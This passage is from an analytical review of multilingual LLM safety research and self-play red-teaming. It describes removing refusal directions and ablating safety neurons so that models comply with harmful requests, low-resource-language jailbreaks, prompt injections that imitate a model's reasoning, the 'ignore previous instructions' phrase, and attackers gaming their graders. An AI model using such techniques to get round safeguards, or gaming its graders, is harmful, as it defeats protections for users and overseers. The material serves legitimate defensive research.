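where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. In the example, this sets the first number to zero. The German harmful prompt moves from (6, 7) to (0, 7), and the model stops refusing it. They can also add some of the direction. Adding 3 to the first number moves the harmful prompt in the third language from (3, 9) to (6, 9), and the model refuses it.

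### One direction in fourteen languages

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction could stop most refusals in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether the same direction works in other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba, to make the PolyRefuse dataset. To find each direction, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, tried every layer and several token positions, and kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most.

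Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested comply with harmful requests far more often in the other languages. The researchers then removed directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai, one at a time, from three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in nearly every language, regardless of which language the direction came from. Adding a direction reduced compliance, to zero in most languages for Google's Gemma 2.

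Yoruba was the exception. All three models already complied with more than half of harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma 2 only cut compliance from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues found that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one can be used in place of another. They attribute the remaining failures to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together outside English, as in the third row of the invented example. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie near their own group and far from the other. The score was 0.31 to 0.50 for English, depending on the model, and 0.20 to 0.29 for German, Thai and Chinese.

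But weak separation doesn't explain the Yoruba results very well. In two of the three models, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German, even though the models refused far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba.

The title limits "universal" to safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses harmful requests reliably. All the languages used to compute the directions met that condition. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The parallel directions are therefore better evidence about the requests that the model already handled well than about the ones it missed.

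### Three languages with less data

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after she removed each language's direction.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
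|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English direction reduced refusals in every language tested. The model refused few Bashkir and Tajik requests to begin with, but removing the direction eliminated 81% and 89% of those refusals, respectively. So refusals in these languages seem to depend on the same internal signal as English ones.

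The reverse didn't hold. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English and made the model refuse more in Bashkir itself. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably work on any language. That conclusion is slightly too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

The method may explain part of the problem. If the model rarely refuses in a language, there are few refusals from which to compute a direction. The signal may also be in other layers. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25.

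Belarusian behaved much more like English, even though it too has little data. Its closeness to Russian may help, but this is only a guess based on three languages and one model.

### Neurons that several languages share

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for shared safety mechanisms in individual neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a model's activations. They searched two models' attention components, which move information between tokens, and ranked neurons by how much switching each one off changed the model's output. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if it ranked in the top 3% for jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary prompts, and as shared if it was a safety neuron in both English and another language.

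Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised attack success by 26 to 37 percentage points, averaged across languages. Switching off only the shared ones raised it by 6 to 12 points in the languages other than English, while switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. Languages with fewer shared neurons also tended to have higher attack success.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's defences in other languages depend entirely on the neurons those languages share with English. The results show that the shared neurons matter, but switching off the full sets of neurons has a much larger effect than switching off only the shared ones, which suggests that neurons outside the overlap matter too.

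Some of the same researchers later dropped English as the reference point. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, looked at the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, and scored every neuron in six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The score for neuron $i$ was

$$\text{score}_i = z\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\rho_i}\right) + z(\Delta_i)$$

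where $\Delta_i$ is how much more strongly the neuron responds to unsafe prompts than to safe ones, $\rho_i$ is the typical spread of its responses, and $z$ puts the values from each part of the network on a common scale. A neuron scores highly if its response to unsafe prompts is both large and consistent.

They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each language. The safety kernel is the set of neurons that appeared in all six lists. In Qwen3-8B it contained about a fifth of each list, or 0.12% of the neurons examined. Six unrelated lists of that length would almost never have even one neuron in common, so the overlap isn't due to chance. Some of the overlap might reflect shared topics, though, because the prompts were translations of one another.

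Switching off the kernel raised average attack success from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 26.5% to 71.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the success rate by less than 3 points. The random neurons weren't matched for how strongly they normally respond, so this comparison probably exaggerates how special the kernel is. Even so, the models hadn't simply broken down, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge decided that the response gave harmful help.

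In another experiment, Xie and colleagues recorded the kernel's average activity during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added that activity while the models answered harmful requests in other languages. Average attack success fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, although the reduction in Llama was small.

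They also fine-tuned the models on harmful requests and safe responses in several languages, changing only the outputs of the kernel neurons. Attack success then fell in five languages that they hadn't used to find the kernel, from 14.4% to 9.0% on average in Qwen3-8B and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. One of the five was Javanese, but the original models were no less safe in it than in German, so this was a weak test of the method in languages where models are less safe.

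The choice of neurons mattered less than these results might suggest. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same multilingual data gave an attack success rate of 8.3% when restricted to an equally large set of English safety neurons, compared with 7.5% when restricted to the kernel. Unrestricted fine-tuning gave 5.5%, but did more damage to the model's arithmetic.

Shared neurons are also more common between related languages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, safety neurons found in German helped more in French and Spanish than those found in Chinese, though both sets helped.

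### When English training reached other languages

These experiments show that refusals in several languages depend on some of the same parts of a model, but training in English alone might not strengthen those parts. It could instead change something the model uses only for English.

An older experiment tested this directly, though for a different kind of safety. Li, Yong and Bach (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024) used DPO, the method DuoGuard uses for its generator, to train several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They then had the models continue toxic text in 17 languages, 25 times for each prompt.

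mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% afterwards. For the larger Llama 3 model, the share fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The training data contained no other languages.

Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 neurons out of 196,608. These responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and some promoted words on the same theme in several languages. Manually reducing the neurons' activity cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training had also reduced the activity of these neurons.

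Toxicity tended to fall more in languages that the model represented more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often they could pick out a sentence's English translation from the model's activations. Across languages, the correlation between this accuracy and the fall in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

This is good evidence that the effects of training in English can spread to languages that share the relevant neurons. But avoiding toxic words may transfer more easily than refusing harmful requests, because the model only has to stop promoting certain words, not interpret the request. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer for refusals. Their toxicity scorer also did not cover any low-resource languages.

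### The case that understanding doesn't lead to refusal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue for the second account in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, using Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In their view, models can represent the meaning of a harmful request in these languages without passing that meaning to the mechanism that produces refusals.

The dataset has two versions of each harmful prompt. Native speakers made the literal version by correcting a machine translation from English, then made the localised version by rewording it the way people in their community would ask. Some changes are small. In one Swahili pair about a fake bank account, the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localised version uses "feki", a loanword from English.

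For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, as in the refusal-direction work. They then calculated how much of the English refusal signal the result contained:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\, r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\, r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

where $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction and $r_\ell$ the direction in the other language. A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in that language stand out from safe ones along the English direction as much as English prompts do. A negative value means that they lean the other way. These are the results for the literal prompts at layer 16:

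| Language | Mistral | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Llama's value for Swahili, and native speakers who read the models' responses also judged that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili. The localised prompts gave similar values, so wording alone doesn't explain the weak signal.

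The evidence that the models understood the requests is much weaker. According to the main text, Mistral clearly understood a request to find a buyer for stolen goods and complied in coherent Swahili. But the appendix notes on the same example say that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the localised one. Many other responses were repetitive, in the wrong language or not made up of real words.

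### What the similarity between the two versions shows

Oppong and colleagues also report that the models' representations of the literal and localised prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. They take this as a sign that the models represent the two versions as similar in meaning. Together with the weak refusal signal, this supports their view that models encode the concepts without acting on them.

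However, the measure compares averages over all the prompts, so it can't show that a model treated any particular pair as equivalent. Both arrows also start from the same point, the average for safe prompts, so they will look alike if the harmful prompts lie far from the safe ones for any reason.

For example, suppose the safe prompts average (0, 0), the literal harmful prompts (10, 1) and the localised ones (10, −1). The two versions differ in opposite ways along the second number, but their cosine similarity is

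$$\frac{10\times 10 + 1\times(-1)}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The distance that makes them look alike may have little to do with harm. The safe prompts came from different datasets in each language. In Twi, for instance, they came from a collection of sentences paired with their English translations, whereas the harmful prompts were mostly questions. Each arrow may therefore partly reflect a difference in the kind of text.

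The similarity shows that localising the prompts changed their average position only slightly, compared with how far both versions lay from the safe text. It doesn't show that the model understood the requests or noticed that they were harmful.

The mismatch between datasets could also have weakened the refusal signal. If the Twi direction mostly captures the difference between a translated sentence and a question, it will have little in common with the English refusal direction, even if the model detects the harm. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and mention that the models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may also distort the results.

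### A harm signal that is present but too low

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the second account. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic. Its harmful and harmless prompts are both translations from the same English sets, which avoids the mismatch between datasets.

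They computed a harm direction $v$ from ten high-resource languages and gave each prompt a score, $s(x) = h(x)^\top v$. In most languages, including ones where the models rarely refused, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. So $h(x)$ usually contained the information needed to tell them apart.

But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones. In the invented example, suppose the first number averages 3 for harmful prompts in the third language and −1 for harmless ones. The two averages are as far apart as in English, but the harmful prompts are below the threshold of 4, so the model complies. Wang and colleagues gave a different explanation, that the two groups are too close together.

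Adding the harm direction restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues used this to build a defence in which a simple classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, decides whether to add or remove the direction. Across six low-resource languages and three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

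The reason for the remaining failures depended on the model. In Gemma 2, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen2.5, the classifier had flagged the harm in 68% of them and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. The title therefore describes Qwen's remaining failures well, but not Gemma's.

Although researchers can read a signal, the model may not use it in the same way. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different English collections, so the score might partly reflect topic or style. Aziz and colleagues tested the classifier on harmful prompts that native speakers of Indonesian and related languages had written or edited. It still worked well in Gemma and Qwen, and less well in Llama. But the harmless prompts in that test were again translations from another collection.

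### Whether the accounts conflict

A refusal takes at least three steps. The model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful, and then refuse. The two accounts mostly concern different steps, and a model could use the same mechanism across languages for one step but not for the next.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports this pattern in a multilingual model. The middle layers detected harm in much the same way across languages. The change that produced a refusal came later and was almost at right angles to the harm signal, so detecting more harm needn't lead to more refusals. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports something similar for three other models. Languages shared far more safety features in the middle layers than in the early ones, and in Llama and Gemma the sharing peaked in the middle layers. But the safety signal was strongest in the late layers,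 where English had less in common with the other languages than they had with one another.

The first step can fail as well. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a harmless answer, which can look like safety. Of 200 harmless answers these models gave in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were real refusals. In larger models, refusal was the most common reason for a harmless answer in every language.

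Both accounts could therefore be right, but about different languages. When a model represents a language well, all three steps may work much as they do in English. With less training data, the harm signal may be present but too weak to trigger a refusal, and with very little data the model may not understand the request at all. The toxicity results of Li and colleagues and the gradations that Ivanova found are consistent with this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), also lists uneven coverage in pre-training among the main causes of poor transfer.

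Some of the findings conflict, however. Aziz and colleagues found a usable harm signal in Swahili and Amharic, while Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English refusal signal in Amharic, and in Swahili only in Llama. Both groups used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they measured at different layers, especially in Llama, and one group used a direction from ten languages while the other used English alone. They also used different safe prompts, which seems the most likely explanation because that difference could produce a weak signal by itself.

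This would be fairly easy to check. The native speakers who localised the harmful prompts could write harmless ones with the same topics and style, and researchers could then repeat both measurements. If the signal appeared, the models would be detecting the harm but failing to act on it. If it didn't, translated prompts would be overstating how well models detect harm in naturally written ones.

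### What each account predicts for English-only self-play

Suppose a chat model trains by self-play only in English. According to the first account, the defender should get better at refusing disguised requests in French and German as well as in English, with smaller gains in languages it represents less well. According to the second, the defender could become very good at spotting disguised requests in English and still comply with a plain harmful request in Yoruba, because nothing in the training repaired the link to refusal in that language.

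The outcome depends on what the training changes inside the defender. In the invented example, an English request disguised as fiction might score 3 and slip under the threshold of 4. Training could fix this in several ways:

| What English training changes | Effect in a poorly covered language |
|---|---|
| It raises the scores of disguised requests through features that languages share | Disguised requests score higher there too, though perhaps still below 4 |
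| It raises them through features that only English uses | None |
| It lowers the threshold for refusing from 4 to 2.5 | The model refuses more harmful requests, and probably more harmless ones |

Self-play rewards all three equally as long as the English harmless prompts stay below the threshold. The third would look like successful transfer in a test of only harmful requests, so a fair test also needs harmless requests in each language.

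Training against the English attacker can't show which account is right, because that attacker never sends a prompt in another language. Self-RedTeam's theorem doesn't settle the question either. It assumes an attacker that could switch to Yoruba whenever the defender was weak in that language, but an attacker that has learned to write only in English won't switch.

Researchers could measure harm scores and refusals in several languages before and after English self-play to see which change had occurred. If harm scores rose in German and Swahili along with refusals, that would support the first account. If the scores already separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, but the defender still complied with the harmful ones after training, that would support the second. The defender would then need some training in Swahili to connect high harm scores to refusal.

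## Do co-trained defenders resist attacks unlike those in their training?

A defender can do well on attacks it has never seen because it trained on very similar ones. This may be why Self-RedTeam's defender did well on WildJailbreak. How much a test shows about resistance to unfamiliar attacks therefore depends on how its attacks differ from those in training.

An attack can differ from the training data on at least four levels. Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to resist English emails that falsely claim to come from an administrator. The assistant might then meet any of these:

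| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same false claim in different words |
| Strategy | An email that imitates the assistant's own reasoning |
| Task or domain | The false claim in a code file instead of an email |
| Language | The false claim in Yoruba |

Testing a defender on held-out prompts from its training attacker mostly shows whether it resists new wording, because an attacker tends to reuse its strategies. To test new strategies, researchers need an attacker that works differently, such as a person or another search method. To test a new domain of work or a new language, they have to leave it out of the safety training entirely.

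In the small academic studies, results against new attack strategies are only somewhat encouraging. For example, AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappeared against GCG, which attacks with strings of characters. OpenAI has run a much larger experiment.

### How GPT-Red plays a round

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained mainly to write prompt injections. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, far more than Self-RedTeam needed.

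Most of the defenders' tasks in *GPT-Red* involve tools such as web search, email or a code editor. A typical round works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside server.
2. It pauses the defender partway through the task and lets the attacker edit something the defender is about to read, such as a web page, an email or a file.
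3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft. It can do this repeatedly, up to a limit.
4. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and language models check that it is valid, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. Training updates both models from their rewards.

The queries in step 3 help a great deal. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, OpenAI found that a series of revised attempts succeeded more often than the same number of independent ones, and that the advantage grew with the number of queries.

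The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real attacker could control. For instance, someone who plants text on a web page can't change how the defender's search tool works, so the attacker isn't allowed to either. The attackers still found loopholes in the grading. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program would always count as a violation.

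When an injection is planted in outside material, the attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing its original task. If the defender refuses to work or writes gibberish, neither earns a reward. This removes two of the problems with earlier games, where the defender could earn a reward by refusing everything and the attacker could earn one by merely confusing the defender.

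GPT-Red's jailbreak training is closer to a zero-sum game. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

### What a learning attacker added

OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to test whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a small GPT-5 model to resist direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The defender faced a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query it, or an attacker that learned alongside it. The defender trained with the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

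This is the most direct evidence for co-training at OpenAI, because the defender took part in the game and the comparison changed only the attacker. But the tests covered six sets of direct injections, and five came largely from attackers that OpenAI had trained in similar ways. A defender that has practised against a learning attacker has an advantage on such tests. According to the paper's appendix, the machine-written sets are closer to the training data than the human-written ones.

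The attacker kept adapting. Its success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including early ones, so it hadn't simply lost its old methods. Attackers trained against a fixed defender beat that defender but did worse against others. They were also more likely to settle on a few strategies, as Liu and colleagues found with Self-RedTeam.

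In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack, even though the defender was learning too. This weakens the argument that self-play gives the attacker an incentive to vary its attacks.

OpenAI's solution was to train GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Suppose each of ten defenders has a weak spot, and one strategy works 60% of the time on two of them and 5% on the other eight. An attacker that always uses this strategy succeeds 16% of the time on average. An attacker that identifies each defender and picks a strategy to match could succeed 60% of the time against all ten.

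An early version of GPT-Red seems to have learned many attacks that were specific to one defender. OpenAI trained it against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had worked on one defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many of them transferred poorly.

Poor transfer suggests that the attacks are varied, but it may also make saved attacks less useful for training. If each model has its own weak spots, attacks collected against other models may miss those of a new one. The prompts that Yun and colleagues saved did help other models, but the test attacks came from the same study.

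### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more robust, although GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders in the self-play game. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement, the company finished training the attacker before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. The results are therefore better evidence that a self-play attacker produces useful training data than that self-play training makes a defender robust.

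For one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender model. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools and files to work on software.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What was new | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
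| Stronger half of the attacks | GPT-Red | Wording, perhaps strategy | Withstood between about 50% and 89% |
| Held-out datasets | GPT-Red | Task | In the same range |
| Agentic coding | GPT-Red | Domain | In the same range |
| Rerun of a 2025 attack competition | GPT-Red | Task | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from that competition | People | Task, perhaps strategy | Withstood all of them |
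| Fake reasoning | An attacker that specialized in it | Mostly wording | Withstood 95.9% |
| Tensor Trust, an online game | People | Perhaps strategy | Better than GPT-5.1 |

Encouragingly, GPT-5.6 withstood at least half of the injections in agentic coding, a domain where it had never trained on them. But the same attacker wrote the training and test attacks, so the strategies probably weren't new to it. The same limitation applies to the held-out datasets.

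The first three results look much worse than the fourth, mainly because OpenAI built the held-out sets from attacks that had already succeeded. The competition result is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that prompt-injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Even at that rate, an attacker who tried 15 times would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI ran the test without the other safeguards it uses when its models are deployed, so the rate in practice should be lower.

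### The attack that imitated the model's own reasoning

The largest improvement was on fake reasoning attacks. Models such as GPT-5 write out private reasoning before they act, and these attacks plant text that resembles it, so the model may mistake the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%.

An early version of GPT-Red found this strategy during training, although outside researchers also found it independently at about the same time. Simpler attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, appeared earlier in training. GPT-Red's discovery of the strategy is better evidence that self-play can produce new strategies than Self-RedTeam's diversity scores are, because Self-RedTeam's attacks relied on a few known tactics.

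The two scores support different conclusions about defenders. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to give developers' instructions priority over users', with a good deal of work on robustness, but that training did almost nothing against fake reasoning. GPT-5.1's score is therefore a clear case of robustness failing to carry over to a new strategy.

GPT-5.6, by contrast, had almost certainly trained against this strategy, since GPT-Red uses it often. GPT-5.6's score shows that a model can learn to resist a strategy once an attacker has found it, but not how the model would respond to a new one.

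The human-written attacks are a better test of that, because people choose strategies differently from GPT-Red. After OpenAI corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had withstood every attack from the 2025 competition. But this was a fairly easy test. Even against GPT-5.1, people had found working attacks in only 13% of the competition's scenarios, while GPT-Red found them in 84%. People had also written their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't look for its particular weaknesses.

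GPT-Red outperforms people partly because it can test its attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. Those are the most important attacks to test on a defender trained against GPT-Red.

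The GPT-5.6 results also lack a control. OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.1 and other earlier releases, which differ from it in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red. A version of GPT-5.6 given the same training without GPT-Red's attacks would show how much those attacks contributed. OpenAI reports that ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

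### Jailbreaks and other languages

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns and attacks that use images. Resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks. A model resists an injection by noticing that an instruction comes from a source without the authority to give it, but to resist a jailbreak it has to judge whether a request from its own user would lead to harm.

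One result from August fits this worry. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on updated versions of the model, attackers tried to jailbreak the updated models over several turns, adapting to their answers. The models resisted these attacks about as well as their recent predecessors.

This is weak evidence that the gains did not extend beyond prompt injection. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test at the models' lowest reasoning settings, but tested resistance to injections at roughly a high setting. It also calls the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

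There is even less evidence about languages. OpenAI's researchers write that their training tasks for direct injection cover a broader mix of languages than earlier datasets, but they report no results by language. One of the six test sets for direct injection mixes multilingual text with odd formatting and special characters that exploit ambiguous instructions, so a good score on it wouldn't show that GPT-5.6 resists an ordinary attack in Yoruba as well as one in English.

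### What OpenAI has reported for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a model whose training continued the GPT-Red approach on a larger scale. The defender withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It withstood 99.99% of the direct ones, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on them.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested the same models with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 attack competitions. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

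The two results need a common scale before anyone can compare them. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would imply these success rates for a single attempt:

| Source of the attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% | About 18-fold |
| Gray Swan | About 2.1% | About 0.6% | About 3.5-fold |

Astra's improvement was thus several times larger against the attacker that OpenAI trains with than against outside attacks. We would expect this if part of the defence were specific to GPT-Red, but the comparison is rough because the scenarios differ and repeated attempts at one scenario are not really independent. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all the improvement there. Still, a 3.5-fold reduction is substantial, so Astra has learned more than how to beat GPT-Red.

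The evidence on jailbreaks is also better for Astra than for GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused a high proportion. In a second test, attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI had held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models.

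That second test probably comes closest to measuring resistance to new strategies, but it can't show that self-play was responsible. OpenAI also added other robustness training for Astra and made changes throughout the rest of its training.

Later releases have been less consistent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports on another GPT-6 model from October. If OpenAI used the same test as before, GPT-6 Sol was only slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol and much less robust than Astra.

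*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its November models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel" in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. But robustness to jailbreaks can also fall from one release to the next, as it did in November.

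### Attackers that adapt to the finished defence

A defence can perform much better in its developers' tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to individual published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and defeated many of them. As the title suggests, the attacker has an advantage because developers must settle on a defence first, and the attacker can then study it for weaknesses.

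Nasr later worked on GPT-Red, and OpenAI's researchers cite the 2025 result as a reason to train against an attacker that adapts. Self-play answers part of the criticism, because the defender practises against an opponent that responds to it. But once training stops, the defender no longer changes, and outside attackers can still adapt their attacks to it.

The training attacker can't reveal every weakness that other attackers might find. Suppose it has learned five strategies and the defender resists all of them. Its attack success rate is then close to zero, even if a sixth strategy would work every time. Running more queries won't expose that weakness if the attacker never tries the sixth strategy.

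A convincing test therefore needs an attacker that adapts to the finished defender and had no part in its training. Most of OpenAI's tests had only one of these features. GPT-Red adapted to GPT-5.6 in the rerun of the 2025 competition, but it had written training data for GPT-5.6. The human-written attacks came from outside that training but were fixed in advance, as were Gray Swan's. Astra's multi-turn jailbreak test had both, although OpenAI built the attackers itself.

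The 2025 result casts doubt on how people test defences, but doesn't settle whether self-play produces better ones. A co-trained defender might still be harder to break than one trained on fixed data, even if a determined attacker eventually breaks both.

### The experiment that would decide the question

To find out, researchers could train several copies of one model and change only where the attacks come from:

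- One copy trains against an attacker that learns alongside it.
- Another trains on attacks saved from somebody else's self-play run.
- A third trains against a frozen attacker that can query it.
- A fourth trains on a large, varied collection of attacks from people and existing jailbreak methods.

Each copy should get the same number of attacks, the same harmless tasks and the same amount of computing. The second copy matters because the results from GPT-5.6 and from Yun and colleagues suggest that saved attacks may provide much of the benefit.

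The researchers would also leave some kinds of attacks and tasks out of every copy's training, such as all fake-reasoning attacks, all coding tasks and all attacks in a few languages. An attack strategy is the hardest to leave out because the attacker may rediscover it as it learns, so the researchers would have to check the training attacks and remove any that used it.

New attackers would then try to break each finished copy. Some should be people, and others should be models that a different group trained from a different starting model. All should have the same number of queries and be free to adapt. The researchers would report how often attacks succeeded after one attempt and after many, separately for each level of novelty. They would also report how often each copy refused harmless requests or failed at ordinary tasks.

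The experiment would need roughly 1,100 independent attempts against each copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% success rate from a 2% one. It would need more attempts if many of them used the same scenario.

If the co-trained copy resisted the held-out strategies better than all the others, self-play would be improving defenders in a way that fixed data doesn't. If the copy trained on saved attacks did equally well, the benefit would come mainly from the attacker's data, which developers could share instead of each running self-play. If the co-trained copy did better only against attacks like its own opponent's, its training would mostly have taught it to beat that opponent.

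## Does a defence trained in some languages work in others?

OpenAI's results for GPT-Red leave open whether a defence survives a change of language. Other researchers have studied this question with other kinds of safety training, using three experimental designs:

- Some test a finished model in several languages. This shows how safe the model is in each one but not why, because outsiders rarely know which languages its developers used for safety training.
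- Some train a defence on translated data and test it in the same languages. A good result shows that data in a language helps in that language.
- Some leave certain languages out of the safety training and test the defence in those. Only this design measures cross-lingual transfer.

An unseen language is one missing from the safety training. The model has usually read some text in it during pre-training.

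### The first warnings

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. The rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found lower rates but a similar gap. (Its lead author, Yue Deng, is not the Yihe Deng who led the work on DuoGuard.) Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to create the MultiJail dataset, which several later studies use. The table shows how often two OpenAI models of the time gave unsafe answers.

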